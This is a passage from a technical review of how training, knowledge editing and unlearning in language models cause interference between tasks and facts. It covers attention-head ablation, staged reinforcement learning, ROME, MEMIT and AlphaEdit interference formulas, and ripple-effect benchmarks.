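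Zheng and Shi mainly measure each result relative to the average for the relation tested. On that scale, the three figures are −0.054, +0.069 and +0.512. The negative figure means slightly less help than average, not harm. Relatedness did predict transfer, but transfer was only slightly greater within the same family than between different families. Under their stricter test, the 95% interval for that difference was 0.003 to 0.236. Most of the effect carried over to relations with no close connection in meaning.

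The reason seems to be a common core of heads. A search over a mixture of all the relations gave 80 "global" heads, and a search on a single relation shared about 33 heads with this set on average, compared with 6 expected by chance. Of the global heads, 75 also turned up in at least one single-relation search, but this is weaker evidence because 19 random sets of 80 would be expected to include about 63 of them. When Zheng and Shi replaced the global heads in the family sets with the next best heads, average recovery fell from 1.306 to 0.959, where 1 means that the distraction is fully reversed. The core is therefore important but not essential, since the other heads could still reverse most of the distraction. The results were similar in two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

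Removing heads also affected questions with no distraction in them, and removing those found on a single relation did more damage on average than removing the global heads. Removing the 80 heads found on countries and capitals, which did more damage than most single-relation sets, cut the model's top-three accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 85.6% to 41.7%. Its accuracy at naming the company behind a product fell only from 85.5% to 84.0%. Removing the global heads barely changed either accuracy. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads needed for ordinary recall, while a search over many relations tends to leave those out.

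### Four subjects in turn

These experiments switched parts off or replaced their activity. Training instead changes weights, and might avoid the problem if each subject changed different ones. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely. They trained it on code, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order, and tested all four subjects after each stage. They then trained it on maths again.

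| Test | Before training | After code | After maths | After question answering | After creative writing | After second maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 43.19 | 59.63 | 66.49 | 59.90 | 57.66 | 66.04 |
| Code | 29.57 | 52.67 | 50.69 | 50.99 | 50.47 | 51.05 |
| Question answering | 60.64 | 60.89 | 60.52 | 62.34 | 62.34 | 62.49 |
| Creative writing | 82.44 | 82.40 | 81.44 | 81.79 | 86.52 | 85.96 |

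Training on code raised the maths score by 16 points before the model had any maths training. The maths score then fell 6.59 points during training on question answering and another 2.24 during training on creative writing, while the code and question-answering scores were fairly stable.

Ding and colleagues first checked whether maths and question answering pulled the weights in opposite directions. They computed each subject's gradient over all the weights and found the two nearly at right angles throughout, with a cosine close to zero. They measured this in a separate run that trained on all four subjects together, not during the sequence in the table. The gradients consistently conflicted in some layers and consistently agreed in others, which the cosine for the whole model did not show.

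A cosine near zero between two tasks' gradients is weak evidence that the tasks are independent. Two random directions in a space of 4 billion dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.00002, so the gradients can be nearly perpendicular just because the model is large.

### Changed neurons and active neurons

The next possibility was that training on different subjects had changed the same neurons. Ding and colleagues trained four copies of the original model, each on one subject, and listed the 10% of neurons in each layer whose weights had changed most. They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was below 0.19 for every pair of subjects.

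Then they listed the 10% of neurons that were most *active* on each subject. For maths and question answering, the index for these lists was 0.515. Creative writing had the least in common with the other subjects, at 0.263 to 0.296.

The index makes both overlaps look smaller than they are. With lists of equal length, 0.515 means that about 68% of the neurons on one list are also on the other, and 0.19 means about 32%. Two random lists would share 10%. So training on different subjects changed mostly, but not entirely, different neurons, and the experiment did not test the case in which two subjects change no weights in common.

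Still, the gap between the two measures matters, because two tasks can depend on the same weights even when training changes different ones. The model could already do some maths before this training, and the neurons behind that ability did not necessarily need to change when it was trained on more maths. Later training on question answering could change those neurons and make the model worse at maths, even though the two sets of changes would overlap little.

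*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) gives a formula for what happens at a single layer. Suppose that an old task sends the activations x into the layer, and that later training changes the layer's weights from W to W + ΔW. The layer then computes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

and the interference is ΔWx. It is zero only if the new weights make no difference to the activations that the old task produces. Whether the old task's own training ever changed those weights does not enter into it. This is why the single-weight chess edit disturbed volcano questions in the two-neuron network.

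Sharing active neurons doesn't determine whether training on one subject helps or harms another. Ding and colleagues looked at the neurons that changed heavily in training on each of two subjects, and compared the directions of the changes. Training on code and training on maths changed these neurons in broadly similar directions at every depth, which fits the large gain in maths from training on code. For maths and question answering, the changes were in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 and in similar directions in layers 14 to 21. Direction distinguishes the helpful pair from the harmful one here, but this compares only two pairs, and the result for the harmful pair is mixed.

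### Why gradients at right angles are not enough

A small training step on one task barely changes the loss on another if the two tasks' gradients are perpendicular. Let L be the loss on maths, the quantity that training on maths reduces, and let g be its gradient. A step on another task with gradient g′ changes the weights by −ηg′, where η is the step size, and so changes L by approximately −η g·g′, which is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) turned this into a training method that removes the part of each new step that would alter the network's outputs on old tasks. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) used the same argument to explain why wider networks forget less, since the gradients of their tasks are closer to perpendicular.

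The approximation leaves out curvature, which is how quickly the gradient itself changes along the way. Let θ be the weights after training on maths, and let δ be the total change that later training makes. Now move along the straight line from θ to θ + δ and call the loss on that line φ(s) = L(θ + sδ), with s going from 0 to 1. Its slope at the start is φ′(0) = g·δ. Its second derivative is φ″(s) = δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at that point on the line. Taylor's theorem gives the exact change:

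L(θ + δ) − L(θ) = φ′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − s) φ″(s) ds

Writing κ for the average curvature along the line, with more weight on the points near the start, this becomes

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) = g·δ + ½ κ |δ|²

Training on a task with loss 25w², where w is a single weight, brings w to 0, where the loss has zero gradient and a curvature of 50. If later training on another task moves w by 0.1, the gradient term adds nothing to the first task's loss and the curvature term adds ½ × 50 × 0.1² = 0.25. With a curvature of 1, the same move would raise the loss by only 0.005.

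A network that has been well trained on a task is close to this situation. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) pointed out that the first task's gradient is close to zero once training on it has converged, so forgetting depends mainly on the curvature. We then learn very little from checking whether the gradients are perpendicular. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) proves that perpendicular steps remove only the first term and leave a remainder proportional to η². This remainder is tiny for one step but can add up over the many steps of later training. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) replaces the perpendicularity check with one that weights the overlap by the old task's curvature.

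The formula also allows for interference that runs mostly one way. The product g·g′ is the same whichever task comes first, so at a given point, small, equally scaled steps on either task have the same first-order effect on the other, but the curvatures of the two losses can be quite different. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on question answering and then on maths, its question-answering score fell only from 63.31 to 63.00.

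Tasks with perpendicular gradients can also interfere because many training methods, including the one Ding and colleagues used, rescale the step for each weight, so the weights do not move exactly along the gradient. Suppose the first task's gradient is (2, 1) and the second's is (−1, 2), which are at right angles. If training on the second task moved each weight by η in the direction that lowers that task's loss, the step would be (η, −η), and the first task's loss would rise by 2η − η = η to first order.

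It is unclear whether curvature accounts for the lost maths points. Ding and colleagues measured the curvature along the part of the question-answering change that they suspected of doing the damage. At the end of the maths stage, it was 4.5 and 7.4 times the curvature along two random directions of comparable size, as their account predicts. But it was only 0.003, and the squared length of the change was 0.058, so the second term would come to about 0.0001. By the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature in that direction was negative. The small second term doesn't rule curvature out, because training loss and accuracy are on different scales. Ding and colleagues also didn't measure the average curvature along the whole path, which the formula needs.

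### Undoing the damage

Reversing part of the change gives more direct evidence. Ding and colleagues scored each neuron by how active it was on both maths and question answering, how much training on question answering had changed it, and how far that change opposed the one from maths training. They reset the highest-scoring 1.3% to their values from before the question-answering stage, without further training. The maths score rose from 59.90 to 61.25, recovering 20.4% of what it had lost. Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it slightly, to 59.49.

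A larger reset of 9.8% of the units, including parts of the attention heads, raised the maths score to 63.68 and recovered 57.4% of the loss. Question answering lost 0.13 of the 1.81 points it had gained. Much of the harmful change could therefore be separated from the useful change, even though both came from the same training. This supports some independence inside the model, although a developer would have to know that maths had been damaged before looking for the neurons to reset.

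It is less clear which of the three scores identified the right neurons. Leaving out the activity score hardly mattered, with recovery still at 18.3%, while leaving out either of the other two halved the recovery. Yet selecting neurons by activity alone did as well as combining all three scores when the selection kept the same number of neurons per layer. These differences amount to less than one point on the maths tests, and each model came from a single training run.

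The second period of maths training worked better than either reset. It brought the maths score back to 66.04 and lowered the creative writing score by about half a point. Fast recovery can be a sign that an ability was still present and only disturbed. The evidence for that here is modest, because the second period took 135 steps and the original maths training took 180, though much of the improvement came early. In a smaller replication with Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the second period took 45 steps, compared with 1,065 for the original training, but the maths score had only fallen from 48.14 to 47.56.

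### Were the subjects unrelated?

Maths and question answering are a poor example of unrelated subjects, because the questions cover a wide range of academic disciplines and some need calculation. In the Phi model, training on maths raised the question-answering score from 38.94 to 47.27. The pair does show that training on one task can damage another even when the two tasks change mostly different neurons, which is a failure of mechanistic independence. It cannot show that this happens between subjects with nothing in common.

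Creative writing is more distant from maths and shared the fewest active neurons with it, but the results are mixed. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on maths and then directly on creative writing, its maths score rose slightly, from 66.84 to 67.16. In the four-stage sequence, where question answering came between the two, the maths score fell by 2.24 points during the writing stage. The question-answering stage may have made maths performance easier to disrupt, or the difference may be chance variation between runs. If the question-answering stage did have this effect, testing a pair of subjects in isolation would not predict how they interfere in a longer sequence.

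Results from other work on staged reinforcement learning are also mixed. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that training on general chat and maths, one after the other, degraded performance on whichever came first. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a stage of training on following instructions lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's coding accuracy by only 0.5%, and a later maths stage improved its coding, mainly on problems about graphs, geometry and other mathematical topics. Closely related tasks can also interfere. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models on several kinds of negotiation, and training on arranging calendars lowered scores for haggling over goods by 0.151 and for job interviews by 0.168.

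## What happens to other facts when one fact is edited?

Knowledge editing is a cleaner test than fine-tuning of whether semantically unrelated facts are mechanistically independent. Fine-tuning changes many weights, and nobody chooses each change. In the most studied editing methods, a formula gives the entire weight change, so one can calculate its effect on every other fact stored in the same layer.

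### A layer as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 1,000 statements such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the model's internal activations to their original values, one at a time. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token (a word or a piece of one) of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Blocks of neurons contributed much more to this recovery than attention did.

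They therefore treated one weight matrix W in such a block as a store. The activations that enter it are the *key* k, which represents the subject, and the output Wk is the *value*, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. Their editing method, ROME, takes the key k_e for "Space Needle" and searches for a value v_e that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes W so that this key produces this value:

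Ŵ = W + δ (C⁻¹k_e)ᵀ / (k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e), where δ = v_e − Wk_e

The vector δ is the difference between the new value and the old one. The matrix C records how strongly keys from ordinary text vary in each direction, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia. Among all the matrices that give v_e for k_e, the edited matrix changes the other stored values least, measured by total squared error. The edit is "rank-one", which means it can change the layer's output only along the line of δ.

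Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, solves the same kind of least-squares problem for a whole batch:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to edit, the columns of R are the corresponding differences δ, and C₀ is a scaled version of C that represents the knowledge to keep. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

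After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, 96.7% of the edited answers were correct. Accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated questions was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. This supports the inference from semantic unrelatedness to mechanistic independence, although GPT-J could answer only about a quarter of the unrelated questions before editing. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced accuracy on the unrelated questions to 0.9%.

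### The interference coefficient

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what a ROME edit does to any other fact in the layer. Let k_j be the key of that other fact. Subtracting its old value from its new one gives

Ŵk_j − Wk_j = p(k_e, k_j) δ, where p(k_e, k_j) = k_eᵀC⁻¹k_j / k_eᵀC⁻¹k_e

The edit therefore changes the other fact's value by p times δ, the change in the edited fact's value. If p is 1, both values change by the same amount, and if p is negative, they move in opposite directions. Since an edit requires a nonzero δ, the other value stays exactly the same only when p = 0.

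With p = 0.1, an edit moves an unrelated value by a tenth of the edit's size. Later layers may well absorb a shift that small and give the same answer. But suppose a developer makes 100 equal-sized edits, each with a p of 0.1 or −0.1 for the same unrelated fact. If the shifts all point the same way, they add up to 10 times the size of one edit. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.1 × √100, or about the size of one edit.

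Hu and colleagues state that interference accumulates linearly, which corresponds to the aligned case, but their measurements of p centre on zero, so some cancellation seems likely. The amount of cancellation depends on whether the edits push in similar directions. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) derives that interference between edits grows with the inner product of their residuals, which are the δ vectors here. Either way, enough edits do harm. When Hu and colleagues kept editing GPT-J with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts declined until it had forgotten them.

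The matrix C makes p different from an ordinary measure of overlap. Suppose keys vary a lot along one axis and little along another, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, so the activations for the two facts are nearly the same. But the numerator of p is 10 × 10/100 − 1 × 1 = 0, because the correction gives less weight to the axis along which most keys vary, and the small difference on the other axis then cancels the large component the two keys share. In two Llama-3 models, the keys for most pairs of facts were nearly at right angles after this correction, while the raw activations showed no such tendency.

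### Which facts overlap

Hu and colleagues computed p for every pair of 128 facts that all their models could complete, in 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values of p were near zero, but a few were large. Within a family, larger models generally had less overlap.

The evidence for the effect of model size is kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values sit near the middle and a few lie far out. A few extreme pairs can raise it, so it does not directly measure average overlap. The largest values also support the effect. Counting each pair once in each direction, the 15th highest p in the first layer was 0.71 in the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.13 in GPT-J.

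The pairs at the top of the list included Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Their p was 0.94 in one direction and 0.82 in the other in the smallest GPT-2, and 1.00 in both directions in GPT-J. Editing that layer to change the developer of one would therefore also change the developer of the other, even though Microsoft made Windows and Apple made Mac OS X. Another pair was the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, both native speakers of Russian.

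Many of the strongest overlaps were between related facts like these. This partly supports the inference, at least in its evidential form, because relatedness was associated with interference. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model performs similar operations on closely related facts.

At least some of these pairs have a simpler explanation. Each key is read at the last token of the subject's name, and in GPT-J the neurons of the first layer receive that token before attention has added anything from earlier words. Two names with the same last token therefore have the same key, whatever they mean. All seven pairs with a p of 1.00 in GPT-J have subjects that end alike, such as "8.1" and "10.1", or "Trabaud" and "Rambaud". The pairs with the next highest p were Windows 2000 with the Honda S2000, and Final Fantasy X with the Honda CBX. Shared spelling probably accounts for much of this, as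 it did for the senses of "bank". Editing methods usually change deeper layers, where the key reflects more of the name, so these examples probably overstate the problem for real edits.

Meaning has a more direct effect when two facts share a subject. The key represents the subject, not the relation, so a person's employer and birthplace share a key and p is 1. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) describes the collisions that result when a developer edits two facts about one subject, which would require the same key to produce two different values.

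*EngramEdit* (2026) uses a different design, writing edits to a memory in which short word sequences have their own entries. After 5,000 edits, 433 of the edited facts shared an entry with another edited fact. Edits failed for 48 of these (11%), compared with one of the other 4,567 (0.02%). This result concerns interference among the edits themselves, and edits that shared entries did not do noticeably more damage to other knowledge than edits that shared none.

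A single ROME edit can make the whole model collapse when the subject is just one token at the very beginning of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces this known failure, which has little to do with how the edited fact relates to other facts.

### Edits that spread too little and too much

Editing one fact should sometimes change others. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, the league he plays in may change too, while his mother stays the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences *ripple effects* and built a benchmark for them, RippleEdits, which covers facts within two steps of the edited one. Four of its six tests check whether the change has spread where it should, for example to the siblings of someone given a new mother, or to another name for the same person. The other two check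 whether facts that the edit should not affect have stayed the same.

In one evaluation, edits often failed to update related facts and often altered facts that should have stayed the same. The evaluation used only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across the models. In GPT-2 XL, with three editing methods, the edited model drew the logical consequences correctly in 27 to 39% of cases. Its accuracy was 34 to 39% on other facts about the same subject that should not have changed.

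After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on the edits' logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because editing a fact about a well-known subject has more consequences for the model to get right.

A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 29 points higher on average when the new fact was put in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", than when ROME edited the model's weights. The model could evidently infer many of the new fact's consequences from the prompt, but the weight edit did not give it the same ability.

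The benchmark provides little evidence about distant subjects. Cohen and colleagues point out that it does not check whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. Most of the facts that changed when they should not have were about the edited subject itself, as we would expect if facts about the same subject share a key.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of editing GPT-J, including ROME and MEMIT, on RippleEdits. On average, only 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same lost their correct answer.

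Huang and colleagues then looked at which edits went wrong. Unwanted changes were more common when the keys of the facts to be preserved were close to the edited key, and more common still when those facts were densely packed. Wanted changes worked best when the keys were moderately close, since facts with very similar keys are hard to change to different new answers. These are correlations across naturally occurring edits, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that they are causal.

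Edits may spread poorly partly because they do not replace the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME edits work largely through "overattention", in which later attention concentrates too heavily on the edited subject and suppresses the original fact. A single sparse mask over the weights, trained on a small set of edits, removed this effect and recovered the original answers for edits outside the training set. The facts were semantically diverse, so edits to unrelated facts shared a mechanism.

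### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a measure that would show where an edit spreads. Let q_x be a question about the edited fact with answer a_x, and q_y a question about another fact with answer a_y. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of the two answers' probabilities, taken over the model's weights θ:

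GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇θ P(a_x | q_x), ∇θ P(a_y | q_y))

A high GradSim score means that the same small change to the weights would raise both probabilities. Qin and colleagues computed GradSim for RippleEdits questions in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, which they edited with ROME and MEMIT. On the four tests where a change should spread, GradSim correlated with how well it spread (coefficient as high as 0.85). On the two tests where facts should stay fixed, they found no significant correlation, so GradSim did not help to explain which unwanted changes occurred.

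The negation failure shows that statements can have similar gradients even when they contradict each other. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients, and their probabilities rose almost in step. The two sentences share a subject and nearly all their words. A text embedding would probably also score them as close, so relatedness in meaning correctly predicts that the edit will affect the negated sentence but does not predict that the effect will be wrong.

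Conversely, two sentences with the same meaning can be nearly independent under an edit. In Baichuan, a bilingual Chinese and English model, edits made in one language often failed to carry over to the other, and the gradients for the same fact in the two languages were close to perpendicular.

The lack of correlation for facts that should stay fixed may partly reflect how Qin and colleagues measured change. They recorded whether the probability of the correct answer rose or fell, which could hide a pattern in the size of the changes. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured only the size. They drew pairs from 11,427 facts on many subjects and edited one fact in each pair. Across three models and five editing methods, GradSim had rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.69 with the size of the change in the other fact. The correlations were higher, at 0.70 to 0.92, for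 the cosine similarity between the two facts' activations at a single layer.

Those figures are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen pairs, because Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes. Some pairs were also more closely related than others, so the correlations do not isolate the effect of overlap between unrelated facts.

### Keeping p at zero on purpose

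If an edit is harmless only when p = 0, one could design edits to meet that condition. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does this by collecting the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and restricting the change Δ so that ΔK₀ = 0. The layer's output then stays the same for every fact in the sample.

The *null space* consists of the directions in key space that none of the sampled facts' keys use, and the edit can respond only to those directions. Suppose that keys have three components and that the third is zero for every sampled fact. An edit that responds only to the third component leaves all of those facts unchanged. If the edited fact's key has a third component of 0.5, the edit has to double it to take full effect. A fact outside the sample whose key has a third component of 0.2 then receives 0.4 of the edit. The guarantee does not cover that fact, and restricting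 the edit to one direction has increased the interference with it by requiring the doubling.

In practice the guarantee is approximate even for the sample. With so many keys, there is rarely a direction that none of them uses, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused when the keys vary along it by less than a small threshold.

AlphaEdit worked much better than older methods. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B on the CounterFact benchmark, 98.9% of the edits succeeded. The score on questions about similar subjects, which should not have changed, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. With MEMIT, an older method, it fell to 51.6%. On a second benchmark, zsRE, where the control questions are about unrelated facts, AlphaEdit's score went from 31.9% to 32.6%. The two benchmarks' scores are not strictly comparable, but the contrast fits the evidential claim, which predicts damage to similar facts and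 little to distant ones.

This method has more difficulty preserving other facts about the edited subject. They share the edited key, and an edit cannot both change a key's output and preserve it. That may be why AlphaEdit had the highest rate of unwanted changes, 71.2%, among the five methods Huang and colleagues compared.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and got closely matching scores for edit success and for leaving other facts unchanged. However, the edited models often generated incoherent text, and the researchers could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code had caused it. AlphaEdit also failed on two of the five newer models they tried, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The researchers suggest that these two models' layers do not fit the assumptions behind AlphaEdit's formula.

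They then made up to 10,000 edits, compared with 3,000 in the original work. The table shows edit success and the score for similar subjects on CounterFact.

| Model and measure | Before | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, edit success | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, similar subjects | 89.5 | 69.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-J, edit success | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
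| GPT-J, similar subjects | 83.4 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 62.2 |

An edit counts as a success when the new answer is more probable than the old one, so guessing would score near 50%. GPT-J's return to 97.8% is strange, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is a real recovery or an evaluation error.

The edits also damaged abilities unrelated to any edited fact. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 within 10,000 edits. Its reading comprehension score fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

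The interference coefficient explains how one fact disturbs another, but when everything collapses at once, that suggests damage to something most tasks need. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the weight matrices of Llama-3-8B in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. Any matrix can be split into input-output mappings, ordered by strength. When they kept only the strongest mappings, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 63% of its performance on general language tasks. Random changes to the strongest mappings also did far more harm than equally large changes to the weak ones.

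They then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Performance fell rapidly after round 10 and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. By then, the strongest directions had rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the originals. Removing the part of each edit that touched these directions kept the model stable, and they tested this protection with up to 20,000 edits. Its success is better evidence that the directions play a causal role than the rotation alone.

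### How a model weighs evidence after editing

When a retrieved document contradicts a fact stored in a model's weights, the model has to rely on one or the other. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested whether editing some facts disrupts this choice for unedited facts.

Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and tested it on 174 other facts. None of these shared a subject with an edit, and the unedited model had answered all of them confidently and correctly. Each question came with a passage of one of four kinds. One kind agreed with the model's answer. The others all gave the same different answer and presented it as a genuine update, as a plain false claim, or as a claim with unsupported authority. For a question q and passage c, the measure was

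M = log P(alternative answer | q, c) − log P(remembered answer | q, c)

At M = −6, the model assigns its remembered answer about 400 times the probability of the alternative. The question, the passage and both answers were identical before and after editing, so any change in M came from the edits.

The average of M was misleading because some facts moved up while others moved down. The clearer effect was a narrower spread of values. For the plain false claims, the spread shrank by 36% after LoRA, a mild form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the existing weights, and by 38% after MEMIT. The edited model distinguished less between cases where it should trust its memory and cases where it should trust the passage.

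To see whether this did harm, Anand ranked the decisions by how decisive the model was and computed the error rate on the most decisive 10%, 20% and so on. The last column of the table shows how much the average of these error rates rose.

| After 1,000 edits | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise as large as the edits | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.005 |
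| Severe random noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | 0.088 |
| Mild LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.102 |

The most important control was random noise of the same size as the edits. It had almost no effect, so the harm depended on the specific changes to the weights, not just their size. In another control, repeating the whole evaluation without an edit reproduced the original scores.

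MEMIT provides stronger evidence than mild LoRA, because it did more harm than severe noise while barely raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Mild LoRA produced the most striking result, since it left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but it tripled perplexity. Severe noise raised perplexity by nearly as much and caused about four-fifths as much harm as mild LoRA, so general damage to the model's predictions could explain a good part of the LoRA effect. All the MMLU scores are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test of only 400 questions, so the test could have missed a small loss of accuracy.

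Editing with LoRA mostly made the model more likely to keep its own answers, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept what it was told, but error rose by about the same amount with both. In another test, the model answered questions using three retrieved documents: one correct, one outdated and one misleading. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after LoRA and to 45.4% after MEMIT. This was a stress test, because real searches would rarely return such a conflicting set.

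Anand also repeated the experiment with facts that shared neither a subject nor a relation with any edit. Error still rose by 0.118 after LoRA, so being less related to the edits gave these facts no visible protection. The edits and the affected ability were still related in one sense, because every CounterFact edit makes a new answer more likely than the one the model had memorized.

The standard checks also missed much worse damage. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, MMLU accuracy fell to chance, while edit success stayed at 100% and the usual test of neighbouring facts looked normal. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen. Anand estimated the key statistics from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection in particular, because its null space depends on those statistics.

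Applying the same 1,000 edits in a different order also changed their effects. With AlphaEdit, final MMLU accuracy ranged from 0.245 to 0.518 across three orderings. The facts were identical in all three, so semantic distance cannot explain the difference.

MEMIT had changed five weight matrices, and Anand tested how much each change contributed. Applying any one change alone barely affected the spread of M, and removing any one from the full edit undid only about half of the loss. A developer who inspected the edited layers one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

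## What else does a model lose when it is made to forget a subject?

Developers have tried to make models unlearn more than single facts, including copyrighted books, personal data and dangerous biology. Ideally, the resulting model would be the same as one trained from scratch without the unwanted material. Retraining a large language model costs too much, so developers modify the existing one.

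### Forget sets and retain sets

In one common approach, developers train the model further on a forget set and a retain set together, minimising

L = −L_forget + λ L_retain

L_forget and L_retain are the model's losses on the two sets, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Gradient ascent uses only the forget term. It worked in smaller models but left larger ones much less useful, as Ko, Just and colleagues explain in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), so later methods added a retain set. Other methods push the activations that the forget set produces towards noise or an unrelated direction, while keeping those for the retain set close to their original values.

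Developers often check for side effects with a general benchmark such as MMLU. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) object that these benchmarks come from very different sources than the forget set, and that developers rarely state how much the two overlap. Subjects near the target, such as bird flu when the target is biological weapons, may get few questions or none. Averaging also hides damage. If 1% of a benchmark's questions are about these subjects and accuracy on them falls by 40 points, the overall score falls by only 0.4 points.

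*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) gives a reason to expect damage to examples whose representations are similar to the forgotten one's. In a linear model that predicts θ·x for an example with representation x, gradient ascent on a forgotten example x_f moves the weights θ along x_f. This shifts the prediction for another example x_q in proportion to x_q·x_f, so the extra squared error on x_q, relative to a retrained model, grows with (x_q·x_f)². If all representations have length 1, an example with a cosine of 0.8 to the forgotten one gets 64 times as much extra error as an example with a cosine of 0.1.

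They also proved that a retain set only partly repairs this. Suppose a retained example has the representation (1, 0) and a correct score of 2, and the forgotten example has the representation (1, 1). Retraining without the forgotten example gives weights of (2, 0). If unlearning instead pushes the forgotten example's score to 0 while holding the retained example's score at 2, the weights become (2, −2). Both models score the retained example correctly, but for a new example at (1, 0.5), the retrained model gives a score of 2 and the unlearned model gives 1.

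Dolgova and Stich's experiments used image classifiers, but *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model, where unlearning hurt performance on retained items more when their representations were closer to those of the forget set. Both studies measure closeness in the model's activations, which need not match closeness in meaning.

### The ripple curve

Rinberg and colleagues measured damage against distance in meaning. Let U(θ, c) be the accuracy of a model with weights θ on questions about subject c, and let θ′ be the weights after unlearning. The loss on that subject is

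Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

The *ripple curve* R(x) is the average of Δ over all subjects at semantic distance x from the target. For a method with no side effects, the curve would be high near x = 0 and then drop to zero. Rinberg and colleagues do not say how quickly it should drop, because a developer may want to remove some neighbouring knowledge too.

They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and used a language model to reduce them to 584 seed topics. For each seed, they ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles whose text embeddings were most similar to it, and used the rank as the article's distance from the seed. A language model then extracted facts from each article and wrote five questions about them, which gave 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics. For the seed "Influenza B virus", the articles ranked up to 10 include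 "Influenza A virus", those between 50 and 100 include "Rhinovirus", and those between 250 and 500 include "Herd immunity". Articles ranked beyond 500 include "Lists of films" and "Berkeley DB", a piece of database software.

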